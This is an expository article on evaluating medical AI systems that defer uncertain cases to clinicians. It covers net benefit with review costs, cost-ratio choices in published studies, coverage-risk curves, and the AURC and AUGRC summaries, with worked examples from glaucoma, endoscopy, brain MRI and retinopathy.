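$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

This is clinical cost in a different unit. The odds at the threshold equal $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, and the number of missed diseases equals the number of diseased patients minus TP. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who are diseased and there are no reviews, substitution gives

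$$\text{net benefit} = \pi - \frac{\text{clinical cost}}{N\,C_{FN}}$$

The model with the highest net benefit is therefore the one with the lowest clinical cost.

The formula contains no charge for reviews. If it counts the final decisions, including those by clinicians, a system can raise its score by deferring more cases. With *R* reviewed patients, the missing term is the number of reviews times their cost, measured in missed diseases:

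$$\text{net benefit with reviews} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} - \frac{R}{N}\cdot\frac{c}{C_{FN}}$$

The table applies both versions to the running example, per 1,000 patients.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Reviews | Net benefit, reviews free | Net benefit, reviews charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone diseased | 100 | 900 | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
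| Cutoff 1/21, no review | 94 | 306 | 0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Thresholds 0.025 and 0.5 | 94 | 16 | 350 | 93.2 | 84.5 |
| Review everyone | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 75.0 |

When the formula includes a cost for reviews, reviewing everyone does worse than using a well-placed cutoff with no review. Reviewing everyone looks best if that cost is set to zero.

Decision curve analysis has a similar charge for invasive or expensive tests. Vickers and colleagues ask how many tests a doctor would do to find one true case if the test were perfect. If the doctor would order at most 30 MRI scans, the "test harm" is 1/30, or 0.033, which the analyst subtracts from the net benefit. The full amount applies because every patient has the scan, whereas in a deferral system the charge applies only to the share of cases deferred. The equivalent question for deferral is how many cases a clinician would review to find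 one case of disease. An answer of 40 gives $c/C_{FN} = 0.025$, which is also the lower threshold in the running example.

### Ranges instead of single values

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so the analyst doesn't have to find the correct one. If a model has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range, disagreement about the cost ratio within that range doesn't affect the choice of model.

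The choice of costs sometimes changes which policy is better. In an example from the 2016 paper, 25 of 100 men have aggressive prostate cancer. Biopsying all of them finds every cancer, with 75 needless biopsies. Biopsying only the men with a high level of a blood marker finds 22 cancers, with 50 needless biopsies. Using the marker avoids 25 needless biopsies but misses 3 cancers, so it is the better policy only if a missed cancer is less than 25/3, or about 8.3, times as bad as a needless biopsy. This ratio corresponds to a risk threshold of about 11%, which is inside the urologist's range, so colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether to use the marker.

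In the running example, the cost ratio can be far off without changing which groups go to clinicians. With a review cost of 0.5, the same groups go to review at any ratio from about 6 to 50. Much smaller errors in the review cost can change the groups. If the review cost is below 0.32, group D should also go to review, and if it is above 0.60, group C should not.

Outside the safe range, underestimating the cost ratio can be much worse than overestimating it. If the true ratio is 20 and the hospital assumes 5, the model classifies group B as healthy, and the clinical cost is 586 instead of 311. If the true ratio is 5 and the hospital assumes 20, clinicians review group B needlessly, and the cost is only 221 instead of 196.

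### Ratios that developers chose

In *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose OpenAI models on images from inside the bladder. They set penalties of 2 for a missed tumor, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for an abstention, then searched for the two thresholds with the lowest total penalty. They reason that a miss carries more clinical risk than a false alarm, and that a small penalty discourages abstaining on every image. They support the scheme with a review of cost-sensitive learning, not with a survey of urologists or an estimate of harm.

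A ratio of 2 implies that a urologist would act only if the risk of cancer exceeded one in three. The weights also largely determine the thresholds. For a calibrated model, the two-threshold rule gives 0.075 and 0.85, close to the 0.05 and 0.85 that the threshold search found for GPT-5.

With those thresholds, GPT-5 answered 889 of the 1,433 white-light images and was right on 98.1% of them. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply about 6 missed tumors and 11 false alarms. With 544 abstentions, the total cost is about 105, compared with 215 for sending every image to a urologist who is always right. If a missed tumor costs 20 instead of 2, which is roughly the ratio implied by a 5% threshold, these settings save almost nothing over sending every image to the urologist.

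For the smallest model, GPT-5-Nano, the lowest-cost choice was to abstain on every image. Prat and colleagues call this solution degenerate, but it follows from their costs, because no pair of thresholds reduced the cost of errors per answered image below 0.15, the cost they assigned to abstaining. Whether the model is useless depends on whether 0.15 is a realistic cost for a urologist's time, and they chose that figure to influence the system's behavior.

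Saidi and Almulla (2026), in *R-GCRED*, estimate the risk of depression from interview transcripts and social media posts. They say their unequal penalties represent consequences "assigned" to the two types of error in an experimental setting, and they do not present the system as ready for clinical use. Assumed costs are adequate for showing that a method responds to costs, but they are weak support for a claim that patients would be better off.

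### Averaging over what is uncertain

When two models' decision curves cross, which model is better depends on the threshold, so the plot alone does not identify one as better overall. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) proposes averaging net benefit over a plausible range of prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, while keeping the cost ratio fixed.

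Prevalence affects every patient's risk. If the disease in the running example were half as common, at 5%, but looked the same in those who had it, the risk in group B would fall from 8% to about 4%. That is below the cutoff of 1/21, so a model without review should call the group healthy.

The user chooses a lowest prevalence *a* and a highest prevalence *b*. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of prevalence, so in a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight lies below 1 in 1,000. For a treatment threshold *t*, the result is

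$$\text{average net benefit} = \gamma\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big|1-y-\mathrm{clip}(q)\big| - \log\big|1-y-\mathrm{clip}(1-y)\big|\Big]$$

Here *y* is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one, and *q* is the model's probability after adjustment to a prevalence of 1 − *t*. The clip function moves any value outside the range from 1 − *b* to 1 − *a* to the nearer end. The expectation weights patients as if the prevalence were 1 − *t*. The constant γ is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A diseased patient contributes nothing if the model would miss the disease at every prevalence in the range, and contributes more the wider the part of the range in which the model would catch it. (This version of net benefit rewards correct "healthy" labels instead of penalizing false alarms, which changes every model's score by the same amount.)

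In the only test, which was small, Flores and colleagues used a public sample of intensive care records to examine a standard score that predicts death in the hospital. The score had a larger area under the ROC curve for African American patients than for white patients, but this measures only how well a score ranks patients. At equal prevalence, its accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients because its probabilities for them were badly calibrated. They say that the sample has too few African American patients to support a general conclusion. The comparison also used accuracy, so it did not show how the method performs with unequal costs.

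Uncertain costs are harder to include. Flores and colleagues report that averaging over the cost ratio as well produces formulas that are difficult to interpret and slow to compute. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) does average over cost ratios, but only within a bounded range. It adapts the Brier score and log loss, two common measures of probability forecasts, so that thresholds no clinician would use don't affect the result. Neither average includes the cost of human review.

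An average over costs can also depend on whether the costs are expressed as thresholds or as ratios. In the prostate example, giving equal weight to every threshold from 5% to 20% favors the marker by 0.006. Giving equal weight to every cost ratio over the same range, 4 to 19, favors biopsying everyone by 0.004. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "uniform uncertainty" changes with how costs are expressed. For a choice between two policies, the break-even ratio is more informative than an average, because clinicians can compare it directly with their own view of the relative costs.

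### Re-weighting a glaucoma study

*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) presents a system for detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from photographs of the retina. A router either accepts an AI classifier's label or sends the image to one of 12 human graders, based on the classifier's output, signs of poor image quality or unfamiliar input, and measurements of the optic nerve. Training minimizes the expected cost of errors and graders' time, with penalties for deferring too much or relying on too few graders.

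The test set has 899 images from three collections: 400 from REFUGE (China), 336 from CHAKSU (India) and 163 from ORIGA (Singapore). The classifier had trained only on REFUGE. Only the CHAKSU images come with real diagnoses from individual graders. For REFUGE, Zhan simulated diagnoses from the graders' outlines of the optic nerve, and for ORIGA, used diagnoses from similar images with the same true label.

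The router reduced the average clinical cost per image from 0.372 for the AI alone to 0.068. Specificity rose from 0.725 to 0.973, but sensitivity fell from 0.932 to 0.887. Zhan attributes the improvement to fewer "high-cost autonomous AI errors", but the system as a whole made more false negatives, the errors with the higher weight.

Zhan's appendix sets the weights at 2.0 for a miss and 1.5 for a false alarm, a ratio of only 1.33, on the grounds that missed glaucoma deserves the higher penalty. The ratio implies that a doctor should refer a patient only if the risk of glaucoma is above 43%. Another part of the training procedure uses 1.8 and 1.2, a ratio of 1.5.

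The reported rates fit 133 images with glaucoma and 766 without. The AI alone then makes 9 misses and 211 false alarms, and the router makes 15 and 21. These counts reproduce both reported costs:

$$\frac{2\times 9 + 1.5\times 211}{899} = 0.372 \qquad\qquad \frac{2\times 15 + 1.5\times 21}{899} = 0.068$$

Compared with the AI alone, the router avoids 190 false alarms and adds 6 misses, so it breaks even if a miss is as bad as 190/6, or about 32, false alarms. Above that ratio, the AI alone has the lower clinical cost. The table shows the totals at several ratios, in units of one false alarm. The last column adds the study's cost for graders' time, 0.113 per image.

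| Cost ratio | Implied threshold for referral | AI alone | Router | Router, graders charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 43% | 223 | 41 | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 247 | 81 | 149 |
| 9 | 10% | 292 | 156 | 224 |
| 19 | 5% | 382 | 306 | 374 |
| 32 | 3% | 499 | 501 | 569 |
| 50 | 2% | 661 | 771 | 839 |

With graders' time included, the break-even ratio falls to about 20. The router did worse on average in ten repeated training runs than in the main result, with a clinical cost of 0.091 and a sensitivity of 0.851. At those averages, the break-even ratio is about 17 without graders' time and about 10 with it.

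A ratio in this range is plausible for glaucoma screening, where a false alarm leads to another eye examination rather than an operation. Vickers and colleagues similarly argue that a threshold of 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for a prostate biopsy but might be reasonable for a skin cancer biopsy, which is much safer. An ophthalmologist who would refer anyone with at least a 5% risk of glaucoma would gain little or nothing from the router once graders' time is included.

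The comparison with other routers is more secure. Zhan tested five earlier methods, which appear below under the names used in the study.

| Method | Share deferred | Misses | False alarms | Clinical cost per image | Break-even ratio against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0% | 9 | 211 | 0.372 | |
| Mao-TwoStage | 40.3% | 27 | 40 | 0.127 | 9.5 |
| Narasimhan-PH | 38.8% | 23 | 34 | 0.108 | 12.6 |
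| Verma-OvA | 74.7% | 20 | 26 | 0.088 | 16.8 |
| Hemmer-MoE | 62.6% | 18 | 28 | 0.087 | 20.3 |
| Keswani-Joint Committee | 46.8% | 34 | 27 | 0.121 | 7.4 |
| MPD2-Router | 43.7% | 15 | 21 | 0.068 | 31.7 |

In this run, Zhan's router makes fewer errors of both kinds than any of the other five routers, so it has the lowest clinical cost of the six at every ratio. But all six miss more glaucoma than the AI alone, and each one's advantage over the AI depends on the ratio.

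The break-even ratio of 32 also combines very different results from the three collections. On REFUGE and CHAKSU, the router doubles the number of misses, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8, and its advantage reverses at a ratio of about 20 in each. On ORIGA, both systems miss 3 cases and the router makes 71 fewer false alarms, so it has the lower clinical cost at any ratio. However, the AI alone was least accurate on ORIGA, at 49%, and Zhan borrowed ORIGA's grader diagnoses from images in the other two collections. The overall ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the number of misses, because it is based on only 6 extra ones. With 3 extra misses instead of 6, it would be about 63, and with 12 it would be about 16.

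## What do coverage-risk curves measure, and what do their summaries hide?

The glaucoma comparison used a single deferral rate for each router. A coverage-risk curve shows how the error rate on retained cases changes with coverage, the share of cases the model answers, so a hospital can look up the risk at the coverage its reviewers can support. Researchers usually summarize the curve by the area under it and rank systems by that number.

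### Building a curve from ten cases

To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts the test cases by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, accepts them one at a time, and recalculates the selective risk after each. In the table, an invented system X labels ten patients and makes three errors.

| Place | Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
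| 1 | 0.99 | correct | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | false alarm | 20% | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.95 | correct | 30% | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.92 | correct | 40% | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.88 | correct | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.83 | correct | 60% | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.79 | correct | 70% | 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.72 | missed disease | 80% | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.64 | correct | 90% | 2 | 22% | 20% |
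| 10 | 0.55 | false alarm | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The curve is noisy on the left because few cases are accepted there. The error in second place raises the selective risk by 50 percentage points, while the one in tenth place raises it by 8. The left end of the curve is noisy even with a large test set. If the true error rate is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is about 7 percentage points with 10 accepted cases and 0.7 with 1,000.

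The curve can also fall as coverage increases. Once it is above zero, each added correct case lowers it, so it avoids falling only if all the correct cases come before all the errors. Generalized risk never falls because it divides accepted errors by all ten patients. Each accepted error adds 10 percentage points, and correct cases leave it unchanged.

Even if a confidence score ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, a model with overall accuracy *p* can be right on at most *p*/*c* of the cases it retains at coverage *c*. System X is right on 7 of 10 patients, so its accuracy at 80% coverage can be at most 7/8. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They tested eight small language models on patients with extremely rare diseases, and none put the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. At 10% coverage, the models' accuracy therefore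 could not exceed 46% with any confidence score, and a hospital that needs higher accuracy at that coverage would need a better classifier.

### Three ways to summarize the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks at all *n* steps:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the selective risk after *k* cases. System X has an AURC of 0.237. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC that the same classifier would have if all its errors came last. That best value is 0.065 for three errors in ten cases, so X has an excess AURC of 0.172. The area under the generalized risk curve (AUGRC), which Traub and colleagues proposed as a replacement, is 0.115 for X. Lower values are better for all three.

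AURC and AUGRC are both weighted sums of the errors, and they differ in how much weight an error gets for its place in the ranking. An error in place *j* contributes

$$\text{to AURC: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{to AUGRC: } \frac{n-j+\tfrac{1}{2}}{n^2}$$

With ten cases ranked from most to least confident, moving an error from ninth place to eighth adds about 0.01 to both AURC and AUGRC. Moving one from second place to first adds 0.10 to AURC but still only 0.01 to AUGRC. Each step up the ranking adds the same amount to AUGRC but a growing amount to AURC, so one highly confident error can outweigh all the others in AURC.

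Two more invented systems show the consequences. The fourth column gives the failure AUROC, which is the share of all pairs of one correct case and one error in which the correct case has the higher confidence.

| System | Places of the errors | Accuracy | Pairs in the right order | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 8, 10 | 70% | 67% | 0.237 | 0.172 | 0.115 |
| Y | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 67% | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.115 |
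| Z | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 60% | 58% | 0.276 | 0.163 | 0.180 |

X and Y have the same accuracy and order the same number of pairs correctly, but Y has a much higher AURC because its most confident answer is wrong. Z has a lower AURC than Y even though it makes more errors and ranks them worse. Z also has the lowest excess AURC of the three, although that measure is meant to isolate ranking quality.

Rescaling AURC does not solve the problem. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports a relative AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. On this scale Y scores 1.10, worse than random, even though it orders two-thirds of the pairs correctly.

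### The case for AUGRC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a summary over all thresholds. It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its ranking, and it should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same. It should assess the ranking in an intuitive way, based on how far the order is from the best one. It should also work with any confidence score and any measure of error. AURC fails the requirements on improvement and intuitive meaning. AUGRC meets all five, though Traub and colleagues also designed AUGRC.

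When every error counts as 1, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy *a* and the share *q* of pairs in the right order:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For X, AUGRC is ⅓ × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.115. This is half the probability that two cases drawn at random are either both errors, or one error and one correct case with the error ranked higher. Two confidence scores for the same classifier share the same *a*, so AUGRC cannot rank them differently from the failure AUROC.

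Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both measures. On five of the six datasets, the three best methods changed with the measure. The rankings were stable when the team resampled the test data 500 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They did not test which measure would be better for patients.

In one of their comparisons, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, a system had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. This was largely due to four of its 446 errors, all within its most confident 27% of images. Those four images were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Reference diagnoses in medicine are sometimes wrong too, so a high AURC can partly reflect confident answers that were right but counted as errors.

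Clinical studies have begun to report both areas. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both and assigns deferred images to radiologists without counting them as correct.

### Estimating the areas from limited data

The AURC of a test set only estimates the AURC for the whole patient population. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that the population AURC is the average loss with each case weighted by −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of cases with equal or lower confidence. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much. AUGRC weights each case by *G*, so an error at the 99th percentile counts about twice as much as one at the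 median.

Zhou and colleagues also proved that the usual sample estimate of AURC is biased in general but approaches the population value as the sample size $n$ grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$. The estimated weights are least accurate for the most confident cases, which matter most. In their tests, a simpler approximation called SELE gave values well below the population AURC, and doubling it, as its inventors had suggested, usually gave values that were too high. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites this work as a reason to report AURC separately for each split of its 917 images, instead of only one pooled figure.

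A later paper from the same group, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), argues that the order of the most confident cases usually means little, although AURC gives them extremely large weights. The paper restricts the area under the curve to the less confident cases. It does this to train better-calibrated models, but the objection applies equally to evaluation.

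Details of the calculation can change a comparison:

- **Ties.** Many cases can share a confidence score, as all 600 patients in group A do. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over random orders of tied cases, so that the order of rows in a file has no effect.
- **Joining the points.** AUGRC for system X is 0.115 with straight lines between the points and 0.130 as a plain average of the ten values. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, notes that this choice can reverse the order of two systems.
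- **Range.** *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a published result whose authors had not documented whether their area covered the whole curve or stopped at 73.7% coverage. For one of the language models tested, the original claim held only with the shorter range.

Comparing areas also requires more confirmed diagnoses than comparing accuracy. If two models agree on every patient's label, their accuracy is equal whatever the true diagnoses are, but their AUGRCs can differ because the models may rank the same errors differently. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama found that establishing which model was better required the true labels of 56–57% of cases on average, even when the most useful labels were chosen with hindsight.

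Another recent measure, DS-AURC, allows two confidence scores and includes cases unlike the training data. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) defines it using the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. The measure therefore describes what well-chosen thresholds could achieve rather than how thresholds fixed in advance would perform.

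### From error rates to clinical cost

So far every error has counted as 1. To include costs, let the loss ℓᵢ be 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct label, and let reviewers always be right. As before, *a*ᵢ is 1 for a retained patient and 0 for a deferred one. The clinical cost per patient is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_i a_i\,\ell_i + c\sum_i (1-a_i)\right] = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_i a_i}{N}}_{\text{coverage }\kappa}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{\sum_i a_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i a_i}}_{\text{selective risk }R(\kappa)} + \;c\,(1-\kappa)$$

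The cost per patient is coverage times the cost-weighted selective risk, plus the review cost times the deferral rate. When clinicians review group C of the running example, coverage is 0.9 and the cost-weighted selective risk is 536/900, or 0.596. The cost per patient is 0.9 × 0.596 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.586, which matches the total of 586 for 1,000 patients.

The first term, κ*R*(κ), is the cost-weighted generalized risk. A hospital can find its best coverage by moving right along that curve while the slope is below *c*, because deciding another case automatically then costs less than reviewing it. If the hospital in the example accepts groups in order of increasing expected cost, the slope for each group equals its expected cost, and the hospital stops after groups A and D, at the same 65% coverage as under the two-threshold rule.

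Neither area equals the clinical cost, because AURC averages *R*(κ) without multiplying it by coverage and neither area includes the cost of reviews. When all errors count equally, the ranking with the higher clinical cost can score better on these areas. The table compares two orders for accepting the four groups, with labels assigned at a cutoff of 0.5.

| Order of acceptance | AURC | AUGRC | Cost-weighted AUGRC | Clinical cost at 65% coverage |
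|---|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence: A, B, D, C | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.236 | 375 |
| By expected cost: A, D, B, C | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.220 | 311 |

Both standard areas are lower, and so better, for the order by confidence, even though that order costs 64 units more for the same number of reviews. When errors are weighted by cost, the other order has the lower area.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *UtilityBench* that two systems with errors at the same ranks have identical AURC and excess AURC, whatever those errors cost. Suppose another system matches X except that its missed disease is ranked second and its false alarm eighth. The two systems have the same accuracy, AURC and excess AURC. If clinicians review the last three patients, X's remaining error is a false alarm, and its cost is 0.25 per patient, including reviews. The other system's remaining error is a missed disease, and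 its cost is 2.15 per patient. Lei and colleagues also proved that AURC and a cost-based area can rank two systems in opposite orders.

Their alternative, UtilityAUC, gives each question its own cost for a wrong answer and averages the resulting benefit over all levels of coverage. Its weights fall with rank exactly as AUGRC's do, so it is close to an AUGRC with costs and rewards. They used it to compare 20 language models on 15,000 questions from medicine and other fields. They took the costs from language models' judgments, which had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human judgments on a sample. In the main comparison, they recorded only whether each model answered or refused, not its confidence, so they hardly tested the models' ability to rank their own answers.

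### Why an average over coverages can mislead

The second problem remains even with cost weights, because an area still averages over every coverage from 0 to 100%. Averaging the cost formula over that range gives the cost-weighted AUGRC plus *c*/2. For the better order in the table, this is 0.220 + 0.25 = 0.47 per patient, which overstates the cost of 0.311 for a hospital that operates at 65% coverage.

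Systems X and Y have equal AUGRCs, but they perform differently for a clinic that can review two patients in ten. At 80% coverage, X makes two errors on the eight retained patients and Y makes only one. If all errors are equally serious, Y is better for this clinic, despite its much higher AURC. Y's one confident error remains at any coverage the clinic would consider, but its other two errors are on the patients sent for review.

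The same conflict appears in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which measured how often models missed cases from critical classes. In one experiment, the deferral policy with the better area under the curve had lower risk at 50–70% coverage but missed more critical cases at 80%. A clinic that can review only a fifth of its patients would operate at 80% coverage, so choosing by area would have given it the policy that missed more critical cases.

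Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some ranges of coverage are irrelevant. *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside the area. For a clinic that knows what share of cases it can defer, selective risk near the corresponding coverage is more useful than any area. The full area is better suited to researchers developing a confidence score who do not know where it will be used.

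### Reporting one operating point

A clinic runs a system with one set of thresholds, so its evaluation should state, for those thresholds, the coverage, the number of errors of each type, the denominator of every rate, confidence intervals, and the data used to choose them. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, gives most of this information and states what is missing.

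The study used a model that sorts brain MRI images into three types of tumor or "no tumor". The model withheld its answer if its confidence was below 0.6 or if its probabilities were spread widely over the four classes (an entropy above 1.0). It withheld its answer on 18 of 1,000 test images.

| | All images answered | 18 images withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 98.2% |
| Errors / images answered | 34 / 1,000 | 22 / 982 |
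| Selective risk (95% interval) | 3.40% (2.44–4.71%) | 2.24% (1.48–3.37%) |
| Generalized risk | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Tumors labeled "no tumor" | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Tumor-free images labeled as tumors | 0 | 0 |

Reducing coverage by 1.8 points lowered the error rate on answered images by 1.16 points. Of the 18 withheld images, 12 would have been errors. Withholding 18 images at random would have left the expected error rate at 3.40%, and withholding 18 errors would have lowered it to 1.63%. The rule achieved 65.5% of that possible reduction. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 42% to 88%, because it is based on so few images.

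The choice of denominator can make abstention appear to lower accuracy. The original records gave an accuracy of 96.6% before abstention and 96.0% after it, but the second figure is 960 correct answers out of all 1,000 images, which counts the 18 withheld images as failures. Accuracy on the 982 answered images was 97.76%.

The thresholds are a more serious weakness. Alshamlan could not establish which images the developers had used to choose them, and does not rule out that they used the test images. If they did, the reported reduction is probably too large. The intervals do not account for this. They also do not account for the possibility that several images may have come from the same patient, because the dataset has no patient identifiers.

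The study's coverage-risk curve also cannot be drawn, because nobody saved the probabilities for individual images. The two known points barely constrain the quality of the ranking, since the failure AUROC could be anywhere from 0.351, which is worse than chance, to 0.996. Saving one confidence score, one label and one true diagnosis per image would have been enough to draw the whole curve.

The overall error rate reveals little about clinical cost, which depends on the types of error. Of the 34 errors, 33 confused one type of tumor with another, and only one was a missed tumor. Suppose a missed tumor costs 20, a confusion between types costs 1, and a review by a radiologist who is always right costs 0.5. Without abstention, the total cost is 53. With 18 images withheld for review, it is 31 if the missed tumor was among them and 50 if it was not. The surviving records do not show which. The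 review cost is also uncertain. Alshamlan points out that withholding an answer costs almost nothing if a radiologist would have read the scan anyway, but much more if it leads to a repeat scan.

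## Why can accuracy on retained cases rise while clinical cost rises too?

When a clinic sends the model's least confident cases to review, accuracy on the retained cases usually rises, but clinical cost can rise too. In the running example, the labels stay fixed at a cutoff of 0.5, and clinicians start with the patients with the least confident predictions. With 100 reviews they see group C, and with 150 they see groups C and D. The extra 50 reviews raise accuracy on retained cases from 95.3% to 96.9% and clinical cost from 586 to 595.

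Those 50 reviews cost 25 and prevent 16 false alarms, which would have cost 16. If clinicians had instead reviewed 50 patients from group B, they would have found 4 diseased patients whom the model had classified as healthy and avoided a cost of 80.

| Patients reviewed | Reviews | Missed diseases | False alarms | Accuracy on retained cases | Sensitivity on retained cases | Clinical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
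| C | 100 | 26 | 16 | 95.3% | 57% | 586 |
| C and D | 150 | 26 | 0 | 96.9% | 0% | 595 |
| C and 50 of B | 150 | 22 | 16 | 95.5% | 61% | 531 |

The policy with the highest accuracy has the highest cost. Suppose the model retains *n* patients and makes *E* errors on them, and the clinic then defers a group of *m* patients with *e* errors that cost *L* in total. The two measures improve under different conditions:

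$$\text{accuracy on retained cases rises if } \frac{e}{m} > \frac{E}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{clinical cost falls if } \frac{L}{m} > c$$

Group D has an error rate of 32%, compared with an average of 4.7%, so deferring it raises accuracy on retained cases. It also raises clinical cost, because reviewing the group costs more than its errors do. With these costs, deferring any group labelled "diseased" with an error rate between 4.7% and 50% has the same two effects. Conversely, reviewing a group labelled "healthy" with a 3% risk of disease would lower both accuracy on retained cases and clinical cost, since each review would cost 0.5 and save an average of 0.6.

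### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy counts all errors equally. When clinicians review only group C, the 16 false alarms make up 38% of the model's remaining errors but only 3% of their clinical cost. Deferring group D removes all 16 false alarms but none of the missed cases of disease.

Each deferral also shrinks the denominator, because accuracy on retained cases excludes reviewed patients. It doesn't count the clinician's time either. If a hospital let the model decide only group A, accuracy on retained cases would be 99% and the cost would be 320. If the model decided just 100 of those 600 patients and clinicians reviewed everyone else, accuracy would still be 99%, but the cost would be 470.

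Finally, most retained cases are healthy patients who are easy to classify. Once clinicians have taken groups C and D, 824 of the remaining 850 patients are healthy, and the model calls all 850 healthy. Its 96.9% accuracy equals the share of healthy patients, and it misses all 26 who are ill. Sensitivity on retained cases can also mislead, because it leaves out the patients whom clinicians diagnose. Together, the model and clinicians detect 74% of ill patients whether clinicians review C or both C and D, and 78% when they review C and part of B.

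### Confident errors in endoscopy

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a deliberately hard gastrointestinal test, in which accuracy rose when the system kept only the most confident quarter of images. The researchers trained five neural networks on a pool of 837 images of one resolution, averaged their predictions, and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions. The system kept the images whose predictions had the lowest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 0.5. When the training and test images instead came from the same random mix, accuracy on the most confident quarter was perfect.

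On the harder test, abstention raised specificity from 0.845 to 0.985 and sensitivity from 0.461 (or 0.417, which the study also gives) to 0.611. But the share of errors that were misses rose from about three quarters to 94%. The reported rates imply that, among the 1,477 retained images, the model missed about 204 of roughly 525 abnormal ones and raised only about 14 false alarms.

The model labeled about 1,140 of the retained images normal, but about 18% of those were abnormal, far above the 2.5% limit in the running example. This casts doubt on the study's conclusion that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases". The model's "abnormal" labels were much more reliable, at about 96% correct.

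Deferral would still be far better than using this model alone. With the running example's costs and a reviewer who is always right, it would cut the total cost from more than 27,000 to about 6,300. But sending every image to the reviewer would cost about 2,950, so letting the model decide the retained quarter adds cost, even with its improved accuracy there.

The threshold also changes which diseases the model handles. The networks' predictions were least certain for mild ulcerative colitis and most certain for severe esophagitis, so accuracy on retained cases is measured on an easier mix of diseases than the one seen in the clinic.

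### Uncertainty about the dangerous classes

A deferral score can target the errors that matter most. *Not Just How Much, But Where* tests one on diabetic retinopathy, using 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections: EyePACS, APTOS 2019 and Messidor-2. The study sorts the photographs into four grades and classes the upper two, which need treatment, as critical.

The model analyzes each photograph 30 times with slightly different internal weights, and each run gives a probability for every grade. For grade *k*, let $\mu_k$ be the average of those probabilities and $\sigma_k^2$ their variance. The score for that grade is

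$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}$$

The sum of the scores over all grades is close to the mutual information, a standard measure of how much the runs disagree. Mutual information doesn't show which grades the runs disagree about. The new method uses only the two critical grades and defers the photographs with the highest $C_k$ for either one.

Dividing by the average keeps the contribution of rare grades from becoming negligible. Suppose half the runs put one patient's probability of severe disease at 0.01 and half at 0.11, while for another patient half put it at 0.45 and half at 0.55. The variance is 0.0025 for both, but $C_k$ is about 0.021 for the first patient and 0.0025 for the second. A shift from 1% to 11% changes the assessment of a rare disease much more than a shift from 45% to 55% changes that of a common one.

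The study measured the share of retained critical cases that the model labelled as not needing treatment, averaged over all levels of coverage. The class-wise score had the lowest average, 0.285. Ordinary confidence did slightly better on overall error, at 0.126 against 0.143 for the class-wise score.

| Deferral score | Area for missed critical cases | Critical cases missed at 80% coverage | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
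|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise score | 0.285 | 30.2% | 82.7% |
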